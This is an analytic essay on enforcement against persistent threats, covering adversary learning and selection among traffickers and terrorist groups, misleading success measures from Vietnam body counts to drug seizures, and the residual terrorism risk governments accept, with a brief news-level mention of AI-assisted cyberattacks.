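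### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The United States has responded to doubts about the doctrine mainly by trying to expand its use. President Trump dismissed Cyber Command's head, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 without a public explanation. In November 2025 the Pentagon announced a new system for recruiting and training cyber forces, partly to keep specialists from leaving. By early September 2026 it was preparing a new strategy with more emphasis on offensive operations, AI and ties with industry, according to *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

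The FBI is moving in the same direction. Its new strategy calls for more frequent disruption operations and quicker warnings to victims, according to *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The booter studies support more frequent operations, since one a year would have little effect on a market that recovers in six weeks. They also suggest that the FBI should vary its methods, because seizing the same booters' domains a second time achieved little.

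A more radical change is the use of private companies. In August 2026 the White House authorised cyber firms to strike foreign targets. *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* (Tucker, 2026) compares this policy to privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy vessels. Companies could supply skilled people whom the government can't hire. But tacit bargaining requires each side to interpret the other's actions, which is harder if an attack might have come from either Cyber Command or a contractor who misidentified the target.

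Others doubt that the present approach can handle China, the most capable adversary. In *The Cyber Gap*, a Council on Foreign Relations report from September 2026, Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue that the United States lacks the defences and the credible deterrent it needs against Chinese hacking. They want to impose costs on Chinese operations, as persistent engagement does, but also to make networks more resilient and rebuild the government's capacity.

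Cyberattacks are becoming cheaper. On 3 November 2026 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026: *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using AI agents built for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people, but the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploit.

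This should make takedowns less effective. Police can close an illegal reseller, but they can't recall an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and losing a server does attackers little harm. The NCSC's evidence favours ordinary defence instead, since good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. Most of these attackers are looking for easy targets, though persistence theorists are probably right that defence alone won't stop a determined state. For now, the attackers' agents are also noisy and fairly easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that this may change if the next tools are built for stealth.

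## How adversaries learn and which ones survive

Booters came back more often after the second wave of police takedowns than after the first. The operators may have learned how to recover, but most of the booters in the second wave had already survived the first, which had probably weeded out many that couldn't recover.

Adversaries can become more capable through learning, in which the same people change their methods, or through selection, in which the careless drop out and the careful remain, even if no individual changes. The two are easy to confuse because the result is the same for the defender. A defender can slow learning by hiding from survivors what went wrong, but this does not stop selection, which depends on whom the defender catches.

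### Selection without learning

Suppose a region has 100 traffickers, half careless and half careful. Each year police catch 60 percent of the careless ones and 10 percent of the careful ones. Nobody joins or changes their habits.

| | Careless | Careful | Total | Careful share | Arrests in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% | 35 |
| After 1 year | 20 | 45 | 65 | 69% | 17 |
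| After 2 years | 8 | 41 | 49 | 84% | 9 |
| After 3 years | 3 | 36 | 40 | 92% | 6 |

Police have removed 60 percent of the traffickers, which is a success. But the average trafficker's yearly risk of arrest has fallen from 35 percent to 14 percent, even though the police are working just as hard. The fraction removed per strike would shrink in the same way in the simple model of cutting and regrowth.

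Recruitment weakens the effect but doesn't cancel it. Suppose a newcomer replaces each arrested trafficker and is equally likely to be careless or careful. If *c* is the careful share this year, next year's share is

0.9c + 0.5(0.6 − 0.5c) = 0.65c + 0.3.

The careful share, *c*, stops rising at about 0.86. The region then has 100 traffickers again, 86 of them careful, and police catch 17 a year instead of 35. If the veterans also teach the newcomers, this learning raises the careful share further.

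A Canadian investigation came close to isolating the effect of learning. Police watched a drug importation network in Montreal for two years and seized 11 shipments, but arrested nobody until the final phase (Morselli and Petit, *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network*, 2007). *Law Enforcement Strategies to Disrupt Illicit Drug Markets* (Dandurand, 2021), a research review, reports that the network decentralised and reorganised under this pressure. Since nobody was arrested before the final phase, arrests couldn't have been removing the less careful traffickers. The traffickers may have dropped partners they blamed for the losses, but most of the change was probably learning.

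### Colombian traffickers after Medellín and Cali

In *La capacidad de aprendizaje de las Organizaciones colombianas de narcotráfico*, Kenney uses theories of how businesses learn to explain why Colombian trafficking survived the loss of its most famous leaders. Learning usually starts with a disappointment, such as a lost shipment. Members look for the cause, try something else and keep what works. The organisation has learned once the new method becomes a routine that outlasts the people who invented it.

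At the industry's peak, about ten core organisations supplied roughly 60 percent of the cocaine reaching American and European markets. Each had one or two hundred full-time employees and coordinated many smaller firms. In the 1990s the authorities killed or jailed most of the leaders, including Pablo Escobar and the Rodríguez Orejuela brothers of Cali. Small groups took over, many with only 10 to 15 members and a single speciality. Estimates from the end of the decade ranged from 350 to 438 groups.

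Many of the new groups included people who had worked for the old organisations, and many middle managers had survived. Kenney concludes that the organisations' knowledge had fragmented but not disappeared. Selection and learning both seem to have played a part, since the state had removed the most conspicuous bosses and the people who remained had watched it happen. The Los Angeles Times article *Colombia's Drug Cartels Give Way to Smaller, More Flexible Traffickers* described the successors as cautious, middle-aged men who had started at the bottom of the two cartels and wanted above all to minimise risk.

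American estimates of Colombia's cocaine output rose from 35 tonnes in 1987 to 60 in 1992 and 165 in 1998, even though the government eradicated more than three times as much coca in 1997 alone as it had from 1986 to 1993. Kenney attributes the increase to the traffickers' learning. The figures show that traffickers could still make and ship cocaine after losing their leaders, but are weaker evidence of learning. Coca growing was moving from Peru and Bolivia to Colombia in the same years, so output could have risen even if the traffickers' methods hadn't improved.

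The successors also learned that violence is bad for business and appear to have largely replaced it with bribery, according to RUSI's *How the Weak Won the War on Drugs*. The government had failed if it wanted less cocaine, but it had done fairly well if it mainly wanted to end Escobar's bombings.

### Learning in terrorist groups

In 2005 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a two-volume study of how terrorist groups learn. *Aptitude for Destruction Volume I* (Jackson, Baker and colleagues, 2005) divides learning into acquiring knowledge, interpreting it, distributing it to the members who need it, and storing it. A group can fail at any of these steps, and police can interfere with each one.

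*Aptitude for Destruction Volume II* applies this to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, Hezbollah, the South-East Asian group Jemaah Islamiyah, the Provisional IRA and radical environmentalists. The IRA is the clearest example of sustained learning. When the British Army learned to jam the radio signals that set off the IRA's bombs, the group changed its detonators, and the army had to change its jammers.

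Aum had far more money and trained scientists, but it never produced an effective biological weapon. It did make the nerve agent sarin, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Police then raided its compounds and arrested its leaders and chemists. The cult survived under another name, but its weapons programme ended because only a few people had the expertise, and they were in places that police could easily find.

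RAND chose the five groups to represent a wide range of organisations, but all of them lasted long enough to become well known. Groups that learned nothing and vanished within a year leave little to study. Case studies like these can show how learning works, but they probably exaggerate how often it succeeds.

### Efficiency and security

A criminal network works faster when its members are in close contact but is safer when they know little about one another. Carlo Morselli and two co-authors called this the efficiency/security trade-off in 2007. They expected traffickers to favour efficiency because they need a steady income, and terrorists to favour security because they can wait for the right moment to attack. Manzi and Calderoni write in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* that later evidence doesn't consistently support such a sharp divide.

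Suppose a cannabis grower reaches a buyer through two brokers, each of whom knows only the next person in the chain. Police arrest the first broker, and the second finds the grower and deals with him directly. The network is now more efficient, because messages pass through one person instead of two, but it is also less secure, because the remaining broker can identify both the grower and the buyer.

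Paul Duijn, Victor Kashirin and Peter Sloot found a similar effect in 2014 in a much larger network. They used Dutch police intelligence to map the people involved in cannabis growing and their roles in the chain from cultivation to sale. They simulated several ways of disrupting the network, such as removing people at random, removing the best-connected members or removing people in particular roles. After each removal, the remaining members looked for replacements. The disrupted networks could become more efficient as they recovered.

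In *Opportunistic Organization of Illicit Supply Chains* (2025), Van der Zwet, Barros, Sloot and colleagues draw two lessons from the Dutch work. Removing leaders achieved little because the network could replace them and coordinate even better afterwards. People with specific skills mattered more to its recovery than people in central positions. According to the 2014 study, a more efficient network is also more exposed, which gives police a better chance the next time, so the study offers a reason to repeat disruption as well as a reason for caution.

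*The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025), a newer Dutch study, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about visibility. In its model, fitted to police data on 295 people with 603 ties between them, people weigh the gains from working together against the risk of being noticed. Simulated arrests sometimes left more people active in crime but fewer links for police to see. The paper's term for this is "criminal opacity amplification".

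The models differ mainly in what they assume about recovery. In the 2014 study, members form new links because they have to fill gaps in a production chain. In the newer one, they may not form new links, because every link increases a criminal's risk. Wiretap evidence gives some support to the second view. Berlusconi (2021) studied a drug network that police kept monitoring for a year after arresting a key member. The remaining members put security ahead of efficiency but kept working together.

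The 2025 result is less alarming than it sounds, because van Elteren and colleagues recorded for each simulation the largest departure from the earlier level of crime at any time after the arrests. This measure is good for detecting dangerous surges, but it counts a brief surge as an increase even if crime then returns to normal. Many of the simulated networks did return to their previous state. Arresting people who connected otherwise separate parts of the network was among the more effective strategies, though the reduction it produced was temporary.

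### The price of secrecy

Not every failed crackdown makes criminals more efficient or better hidden. If it did, the oldest groups would be unstoppable, and they plainly aren't. Hiding makes a group harder to run. Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma* treats terrorist groups as organisations whose members may steal, avoid dangerous work or attack targets that embarrass the cause. An ordinary employer would ask for receipts and dismiss the worst offenders, but a terrorist leader who does so creates evidence and risks a dismissed bomber going to the police.

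Suppose each message between a leader and his operatives has a 1 percent chance of exposing them. A leader who sends 100 messages to supervise a plot has a 63 percent chance of exposure. If he sends only 20, the risk falls to 18 percent, but he knows much less about what his men are doing with the money. Al-Qaeda in Iraq kept payrolls and expense records despite the danger, and American forces captured many of them.

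Shapiro thinks these burdens normally keep terrorist groups from operating effectively. According to Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015), he calls the organisation behind the 9/11 attacks "the exception that proves the rule" because al-Qaeda had a secure base in Afghanistan, which such groups could no longer expect. Later attacks fit this view fairly well. Hamas prepared the 7 October attack in territory it governed, where it could train thousands of fighters. The Islamic State's Khorasan province had no such freedom in Afghanistan, and its attack near Moscow was much smaller.

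Manzi and Calderoni's simulation, published in March 2026, gives some idea of how much a drug gang might lose by operating secretly. It models five years of a cocaine-dealing group based on a Camorra clan in Naples. The group starts with 44 members, who buy, package and sell the drug. An efficient version of the group holds larger stocks, recruits for skill and buys even when conditions are risky. A secure version handles smaller amounts and recruits people it trusts. After two years, police arrest a fixed share of the members and seize their drugs.

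| Members arrested in the raid | Efficient groups still active after five years | Secure groups still active after five years |
|---|---|---|
| No raid | about 85% | under 50% |
| 10% | 49% | 17% |
| 20% | 36% | 15% |
| 40% | 19% | 15% |
| 60% | 10% | 12% |

The efficient groups did better at every level except the highest, even though they lost more members to routine arrests. About 97 percent of collapses happened because a group could no longer cover its costs, often after arrests had weakened it. When Manzi and Calderoni made secrecy more extreme, more than 95 percent of the groups failed.

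In a second set of simulations, secure groups faced fewer, later and smaller raids, and they outlasted the efficient ones at every level except the lowest. This result depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions. They scheduled about one raid for each secure group and 2.5 for each efficient one, and acknowledge that no data establish those numbers. The simulations are better evidence that secrecy makes groups less efficient than that its benefits outweigh that loss. They also follow one group at a time, so they can't show whether a rival would take over that group's customers.

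### What decides the outcome

An organisation's chances of survival depend heavily on how quickly it can replace the people it loses. The average number of empty posts equals arrests per month multiplied by the months needed to fill each vacancy. If police arrest two street dealers a month and each is replaced within a week, about half a post is empty on average. If they arrest one chemist every four months and it takes a year to find and train another, three posts are empty. A group with 34 dealers wouldn't notice the missing dealers, but a group with four chemists might have to stop production if it lost three. This is probably why skilled people mattered more than leaders in the Dutch cannabis trade, and why the Islamic State in Iraq suffered more from losing whole layers of commanders than from losing its caliph.

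Survivors also have to find out what went wrong. Small, separate cells are safer, but if police arrest a whole cell, no one is left to warn the others how police found it. In the Brightwood neighbourhood of Indianapolis, a covert operation sent more than two dozen long-standing offenders to prison at about the same time. Dandurand reports that calls to police about serious crime fell significantly in each of the next two years, with no sign of a violent struggle for the market. Calls about drugs did not fall significantly. The operation had removed a violent group and most of what it knew, but new dealers probably needed little of that knowledge.

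False information can hinder an opponent as much as a lack of information. In *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, Duxbury and Haynie (2020) simulated attacks on an online drug market with 7,295 users. Removing the most important users worked when police could do it on a large scale, but flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more trade when police could reach only a small part of it. Adversaries can also use deception, as Hamas probably did when it told Israeli eavesdroppers what they expected to hear.

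Pauses in enforcement give survivors time to use what they have learned. Dandurand quotes two Australian researchers, Lisa Maher and David Dixon, who described a "pattern of crackdown and back-off" in heroin policing. They argued that the threat of occasional enforcement encourages dealers to organise enough to protect themselves, and increases the potential for police corruption. In Manzi and Calderoni's simulations, groups were less likely to survive repeated raids, especially raids close together. Early raids also did more damage than late ones, although this is partly because groups raided late had less simulated time left in which to collapse.

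The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) also favours continuous work over single large operations, and recommends watching how a network changes after each intervention and adjusting the next one. Police can do this only if they keep their sources after the arrests. Van der Zwet and colleagues found that brokers whom police rarely notice were crucial to recovery in their simulations, so a force that closes the case after catching the visible members may miss the people who will rebuild the network.

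The defender can learn too. Kenney calls the contest between governments and their opponents "competitive adaptation" (*From Pablo to Osama*, 2006). Selection favours people who are good at avoiding existing police methods, but they may be badly prepared for a new one. Many European traffickers adopted EncroChat, an encrypted phone service, to escape ordinary wiretaps. French and Dutch police broke into it in 2020 and read the messages of criminals who had taken more care than most. Van Elteren and colleagues report more than 800 arrests in the joint operation with Britain, but also that British drug markets quickly rebounded to record levels.

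## Why the usual measures of success mislead

The EncroChat operation was a success by its number of arrests but not by its lasting effect on British drug markets. Arrests, raids, seizures and air strikes are measures of activity, or what the government itself does. Other measures track the adversary's capacity, such as its fighters, weapons or tonnes of cocaine, or the harm the public suffers, such as deaths, attacks and overdoses. Activity is the easiest to count because officials control it and record it. Capacity is mostly hidden, and harm can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the campaign.

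A government that tries to defeat an adversary usually learns eventually whether its measures of success were right. Between 2014 and 2019, the Islamic State's loss of its cities was visible on a map, whatever officials claimed about dead fighters. A government that follows a managed-threat doctrine gets no such final check, and it also uses its measures to decide when and how hard to strike next. Suppose an adversary's capacity doubles between strikes, and officials believe each strike destroys half of it when the true figure is 40 percent. Over five cycles, officials would report five successful strikes while the adversary's peak capacity rose by 20 percent per cycle, to about two and a half times its original level.

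### Body counts in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam hoped to kill communist troops faster than the enemy could replace them. Their main evidence was the body count, the number of enemy dead that troops reported after a battle. Moïse explains in *The War in Numbers* that an officer who reported low counts damaged his chances of promotion. Some officers counted dead civilians as soldiers or invented a figure. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled superiors telling him over the radio to make one up. Douglas Kinnard later sent questionnaires to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, according to War Room (2026). One general Kinnard quoted called the count "a fake – totally worthless."

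The total was probably not far wrong, however. Artillery and bombing killed many soldiers whose bodies nobody counted, and Moïse thinks these deaths at least roughly balanced the invented ones. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, puts the overall error at no more than 15 or 20 percent. An accurate body count would not have corrected what Askonas considers the American command's worse mistake, which was to underestimate how many losses North Vietnam would accept and how well its troops could limit them by avoiding battle.

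The body count also changed how the army fought. Askonas applies Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Officers held field commands for six or twelve months, which was enough time to kill people but not to build up local government. In one operation, the 9th Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but only 748 captured weapons, or about one for every 15 bodies. The division's commander was later promoted. American advisers caused a similar problem at sea in 1964, when they began judging South Vietnamese coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats searched. Patrols went to crowded waters, where they could search many boats quickly, instead of places where they were more likely to find the enemy.

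Estimates of enemy strength were worse than the body count. By mid-1967 even the lowest figures analysts could defend pointed to well over 400,000 communist personnel, but the official total was 297,000. The command's intelligence chief told his officers that headquarters "will not accept a figure in excess of the current strength figure". That October the command dropped militias and political staff from the total, which fell to about 236,000. When the communists launched the Tet Offensive at the end of January 1968, the command listed 55,744 troops in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July it had revised the January figure to 93,501. Moïse thinks better estimates might have made warnings of an offensive more credible.

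### Ten thousand dead fighters

American officials mostly avoided body counts after Vietnam. In June 2015, about ten months into the air campaign against the Islamic State, Deputy Secretary of State Antony Blinken broke what NBC News called a long-held taboo by telling French radio that the group had lost more than 10,000 fighters. GantNews reported that US officials still stood by the CIA's estimate from the previous autumn, which put the group's strength at 20,000 to 31,500. Analysts cited in PBS's *What an estimate of 10,000 ISIS fighters killed doesn't tell us* took the death toll as a sign that the group was much bigger than Western intelligence had assumed. In February 2016 the White House gave a new estimate of about 25,000 fighters, down from about 31,000 (RFE/RL 2016).

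Heavy recruitment could explain why the group's strength fell so little, but so could a wrong estimate of how many fighters had been killed or how many were still alive. The CIA's estimate had a range of 11,500 fighters, so the group could have shrunk by 10,000 and still been within that range.

Two complainants alleged that senior intelligence officials at US Central Command were making the campaign look more successful than it was. The Pentagon's inspector general assigned more than 30 staff, who interviewed 120 witnesses and searched over 17 million files. The resulting report to Congress, Fine (2017), *Department of Defense Office of Inspector General Report of Investigation on Allegations*, found no falsified intelligence and no intentional or systematic distortion. But almost half of the analysts who gave an opinion believed that their leaders were skewing the reports, for instance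 by demanding stronger proof of bad news. A congressional Joint Task Force had been harsher, concluding that management changes led to reports inconsistent with the judgments of many senior analysts.

Editors who require more proof for bad news than for good can mislead readers even if no one lies. Suppose analysts write ten accurate reports of progress and ten accurate reports of setbacks, and editors approve nine of the progress reports but only six of the setback reports. A general who reads all 15 will find that 60 percent describe progress, although the analysts wrote equal numbers of each.

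### Record drug seizures

The amount of a drug that police seize depends on both how much traffickers ship and how good the police are at finding it. The figures in this table are invented.

| Market | Tonnes shipped | Share seized | Tonnes seized | Tonnes delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| After it doubles | 200 | 8% | 16 | 184 |
| After it halves | 50 | 16% | 8 | 42 |

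When the market doubles, seizures rise by 60 percent. The police can announce a record, even though they catch a smaller share of the supply and more than twice as much reaches customers. When the market halves, seizures fall by 20 percent, even though the police catch a larger share and less than half as much reaches customers.

Cocaine seizures can rise while the supply reaching consumers also grows. *Cocaine manufacture and seizures*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), reports that production rose more than fourfold between 2014 and 2024 and that seizures broadly kept pace. The correlation between the two from 2005 to 2024 is 0.95. UNODC's *Global cocaine market* estimates that the amount left for consumers after seizures could have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024. The UK government nevertheless presented record cocaine seizures of nearly 19 tonnes in the year to March 2022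 as an achievement.

Opiate seizures fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024, mainly because the Taliban banned opium poppies and stocks ran down, according to UNODC's *Trends in global seizures*. But scarcity doesn't always reduce seizures. Seizures of captagon, an amphetamine pill, soared after the fall of Assad disrupted production in Syria, because traffickers were selling off their stocks, as UNODC's research chief explained in CND Blog's *CND Chair’s Special Event to commemorate the International Day against Drug Abuse* (2026). A rise in seizures can therefore accompany either a boom or a collapse in production.

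Dividing cocaine seizures by production can overstate the share that authorities catch, because production is estimated as pure cocaine, while countries often report the weight of seizures with everything dealers have mixed in. In 2023 the world produced 3,708 tonnes and authorities seized 2,275, or 61 percent, according to UN figures on ReliefWeb. If the seized cocaine was 70 percent pure on average, the share drops to 43 percent.

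### What a quiet period means

An armed group that stops attacking may be deterred, recovering from losses or preparing a larger attack. The attack count is zero in each case, but the sensible responses differ. A government might leave a deterred group alone, strike a recovering one before it regains its strength, and reinforce its defences against one that is preparing. Israeli officers who believed Hamas was deterred chose the wrong response. A group can also move from one condition to another while the count stays at zero, for example by recovering fully and then deciding to attack.

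The problem is worse when attacks are rare. Suppose a group left alone would carry out a major attack once every ten years on average, at random, and a government hopes that its policy has halved that rate. The chance of five years without a major attack is 61 percent if the policy does nothing and 78 percent if it works. An analyst who began with even odds that the policy works should be only 56 percent confident of it after five such years. Better evidence has to come from other measures, such as recruitment, weapons purchases and training.

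### Why bad measures last

War assessments tell taxpayers how a campaign is going and help strategists decide what to do next, according to a review of Ben Connable's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), a RAND study of counterinsurgency. These purposes conflict when the news is bad. In October 1963 the US State Department used the kind of statistics that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara favoured to show that the war in Vietnam was going badly. McNamara was furious and asked the secretary of state to make sure it didn't happen again, although by December he accepted this conclusion. Four years later, General William Westmoreland blocked higher estimates of enemy strength because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react.

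Agencies also prefer activity measures for the more ordinary reason that they can deliver what they promise. A police chief can promise 10 percent more arrests, but not 10 percent fewer overdoses. Bacon, writing on British drug policing, quotes the government's own 2017 evaluation, which found too little evidence "to robustly measure the overall impact of enforcement". Ministers went on reporting arrests and seizures, probably because those were the figures they had. The temptation to rely on such figures is stronger under a managed-threat doctrine, because nobody expects the threat to disappear or is embarrassed when it persists.

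Activity figures are still useful for checking whether an agency did the work it was paid for. Askonas suggests that even the body count would have remained useful if headquarters had collected it in secret, because officers would have had no reason to inflate it.

### Price and purity

The price of a pure gram is a better guide to drug supply than the weight of seizures. If a gram of heroin costs $100 and is half pure, a pure gram costs $200. If dealers dilute the heroin to 40 percent purity and charge the same, a pure gram costs $250. UNODC's *Drug Trafficking and Cultivation* (2026) notes that short-term changes in supply tend to appear in purity first, while street prices stay fairly stable. The record cocaine seizures were a poor sign of success, because purity rose and prices fell, as Cyprus Mail's *Global trade in cocaine, methamphetamine is booming* (2026) reports. But UNODC lacks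 the purity data to calculate the price of a pure gram of American cocaine or heroin from 2019 onwards.

Purity can also mislead. Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, argued that a shortage of fentanyl helped cut American fentanyl deaths by over a third between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. Driscoll (2026), in *Study*, explains that they thought Chinese restrictions on the chemicals used to make the drug had probably caused the shortage. Part of their evidence was a fall in the purity of fentanyl powder tested by the US Drug Enforcement Administration, from about 25 percent to 11 percent.

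Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, then compared the purity figures with deaths by region. Between July 2022 and September 2023 national purity doubled, but the fentanyl death rate fell by 45 percent in the Midwest and rose only in the West. National deaths correlated more strongly with consumer price inflation (0.63) than Vangelov and colleagues had found with purity (0.37), although nobody thinks inflation made fentanyl deadlier. The agency had also temporarily told its laboratories to concentrate on large wholesale samples, which are usually purer, so some of the recorded change may reflect which samples they tested. A shortage may still have occurred, since users on Reddit were complaining of one in mid-2023 and Canada had a similar decline. But a single national purity figure gives the argument little support.

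### Deaths, hospital records and urine tests

Doctors and coroners don't depend on a police campaign for promotion, so their records are harder for the police to distort. Clinics can add direct evidence of what people take. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* used urine tests from people entering treatment, so its results don't depend on what the police seize. Such data would reveal a drug market that has become peaceful but whose customers are still dying from the drugs.

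Harm data are much worse at showing why harm changed than at showing that it changed. Dasgupta told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that fewer people were starting to use fentanyl and many users had cut back or stopped using alone, which would reduce deaths even if the supply stayed the same. The College of Policing found six studies of how arresting suppliers or seizing drugs affects harm, of which two linked enforcement to less harm and four to more. Harm data would also have given no warning of the 7 October attack, because Hamas's preparations hurt nobody before the attack began.

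### Replacement rates

The main error in Vietnam was that commanders knew far more about enemy losses than about how long the enemy could keep replacing them. An estimate of replacements would have addressed this. Such an estimate also made the model of cartel recruitment in Mexico more informative than a list of arrests. The number of recruits equals the group's losses plus any change in its size.

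The replacement rate is hard to calculate because its inputs are uncertain. If the Islamic State lost 10,000 fighters and had between 20,000 and 31,500 both before and after those losses, it could have recruited anywhere from zero to 21,500 people. Officials would have needed independent evidence, such as border records or captured payrolls, to narrow that range. Even a precise replacement rate would have been little help against the Islamic State's attack near Moscow, which needed only a few gunmen.

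### Tests by a separate team

A separate team can measure some results directly. High Point's police tried to buy drugs to check whether their warnings to dealers had worked, and customs services could similarly send dummy drug shipments through a port and count how many their officers find. This would estimate the share of drugs seized without requiring a figure for total production, but a precise estimate would take many shipments. If officers found 10 of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 percent, so the test could not detect a decline from 10 percent to 8.

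Intelligence reports also need checking. The inspector general's team randomly sampled 140 Central Command intelligence products and recorded whether each edit made the Islamic State look stronger or weaker. The team found no significant slant over the whole period, though edits that made the group look weaker were more common between October 2014 and January 2015. A routine check of this kind could have found the pattern as it developed, instead of after a complaint and a long investigation.

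A second team of analysts doesn't help much, even if it is independent, when others can ignore its findings. In 1967 the CIA argued for higher estimates of communist strength in Vietnam, but the military command kept its own figure low. A second team also doesn't help much if it shares the first one's assumptions. Another group of Israeli analysts who also believed that Hamas wanted calm might well have explained away the same training exercises.

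### Thresholds fixed in advance

In May 2014 several Central Command analysts recommended raising the alert level for Iraq. Their leaders decided to keep assessing the situation, and Mosul fell to the Islamic State in June. Fine judged this a reasonable decision made in good faith. That is a good argument for setting thresholds beforehand, since reasonable people can keep waiting for slightly more evidence until it is too late. But a higher alert level alone would probably not have saved Mosul, so a threshold is useful only if it triggers an action.

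Israel could have adopted a rule, for example, that any rehearsal of an assault on border posts would send two more battalions to the Gaza border until someone outside Southern Command had explained the rehearsal. That rule would probably have put more troops on the border before 7 October, but it would also have produced false alarms. If rehearsals occurred three times a year and the troops stayed for a month each time, they would spend a quarter of the year there, and commanders would soon want a less sensitive rule.

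The definitions used to measure a threat also have to stay fixed. A rule to reconsider the war if enemy strength in Vietnam passed 300,000 would have achieved nothing, because the command could remove the militias from the total. An adversary that learns the threshold can stay just below it, which is a reason to keep the exact threshold secret. Secrecy would prevent the public from checking whether the government obeyed its own rule, so a parliamentary committee or another outside body would need a copy of the rule.

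## How much remaining terrorism risk the public accepts

A government that decides to tolerate some violence eventually has to defend that decision in public. Reginald Maudling, the British Home Secretary, tried to at a press conference in Northern Ireland on 15 December 1971. He doubted that one could speak of eliminating the IRA completely, and said the security forces aimed to "reduce their level of violence to something like an acceptable level".

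Maudling was passing on military advice. Army officers had already been telling reporters that they couldn't reduce the violence to nil, according to the BBC radio programme World at One (1971), and their commander had just confirmed this to Maudling. Maudling wouldn't specify what level of violence he had in mind. Seven weeks earlier, he had told the House of Commons that government policy was to defeat terrorism, according to Hansard (1971), the official record of its debates.

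Eleven days before the remark, loyalists, who fought to keep Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom, killed 15 Catholics with a bomb in a Belfast bar. Four days before it, an IRA bomb in a furniture shop killed four Protestants, two of them small children. The unionist politician Ian Paisley told the Northern Ireland Parliament that no level of violence was acceptable. On 23 December Prime Minister Edward Heath visited Northern Ireland and said he was determined to end the violence, according to the chronology kept by CAIN, an archive on the conflict at Ulster University.

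### Northern Ireland after the remark

The table uses Malcolm Sutton's index of deaths in the conflict. The last column assumes a population of 1.5 million and slightly overstates the risk, because some victims died outside Northern Ireland.

| Period | Deaths | Average per year | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–71 | 213 | 71 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 1972–76 | 1,586 | 317 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 1977–94 | 1,585 | 88 | 1 in 17,000 |
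| 1995–2001 | 148 | 21 | 1 in 71,000 |

The year after Maudling's remark was the deadliest of the conflict, with 480 deaths. From 1977 the violence stayed at a much lower level for eighteen years, roughly as he had described. It fell steeply again only after the IRA and the main loyalist groups declared ceasefires in 1994. A political settlement, the Good Friday Agreement, followed in 1998.

In *Uncivil War* (2023), Huw Bennett argues that the army prevented a civil war and kept violence at a level acceptable to most people in England, Scotland and Wales, but didn't do enough to make a settlement viable. A massive troop deployment significantly reduced violence in the summer of 1972, but the government didn't sustain the deployment, partly because it had promised soldiers to NATO. Bennett also thinks the army was too lenient with loyalist groups and underestimated how many people supported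 the IRA to protect their own neighbourhoods.

In *An Acceptable Level of Violence*, Rory Butcher puts more of the blame on unionists, whose general strike brought down a power-sharing government in 1974. Both explanations are probably right. The British government couldn't make unionists share power, but it had less reason to keep trying when most British voters could ignore the violence.

How much violence the public accepts depends partly on who suffers it. In a 2018 Irish Times article about the 158 people killed since the Good Friday Agreement, Paul Nolan observed that most of the killings had happened in deprived neighbourhoods and attracted little political attention.

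### Kerry's "nuisance" and Britain's CONTEST strategy

In 2004 John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for US president, told the New York Times Magazine that Americans had to get back to a time when terrorists were only "a nuisance". He compared terrorism to prostitution and illegal gambling, which police never expect to end (reprinted in The Spokesman-Review). President Bush replied at a rally that his goal was to defeat terror, not to reduce it to "some acceptable level of nuisance". Salon (2004) pointed out that Bush had earlier said of the war on terror, in August, "I don't think you can win".

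Kerry's word "nuisance" seems to have offended people more than the idea behind it did. When a CNN presenter said that Kerry had been widely criticised, Columbia Journalism Review objected that the criticism had come from the Bush campaign. Even The New York Sun's *Why John Kerry Scares Me* accepted that nobody could eliminate terrorism completely, and attacked Kerry's methods instead.

British governments have said much the same since 2003 without a scandal. Their counterterrorism strategy, CONTEST, aims to reduce the risk from terrorism "so that people can go about their lives freely and with confidence". The Home Office used those words under a Labour government in 2009 and kept them under Conservative ones. In his foreword to the 2018 version, Home Secretary Sajid Javid wrote that "it will never be possible to stop every attack". *Counter-terrorism strategy (CONTEST) 2023* repeats that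 the government cannot reduce the risk to zero.

David Omand, who designed CONTEST, defined expected risk in *Science advice and the management of risk in government and business* (2010) as likelihood multiplied by vulnerability and by impact. CONTEST's Prevent and Pursue programmes try to make attacks less likely, Protect makes targets less vulnerable, and Prepare limits the damage. If each of the three factors falls by 20 percent, the expected risk falls by about half. In *How the UK managed counter-terrorism after 9/11*, Omand judged the strategy a success despite the London bombings of 2005, because normal life had continued.

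Ministers have been more careful than Maudling, saying that the police can't stop every attack rather than calling some violence acceptable, which sounds like approval. The size of the risk probably matters more than the wording. The Home Office counts 99 deaths from domestic terrorist attacks between January 2005 and July 2023, a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 12 million. In Northern Ireland in 1971 the risk was about 1 in 9,000, more than a thousand times higher.

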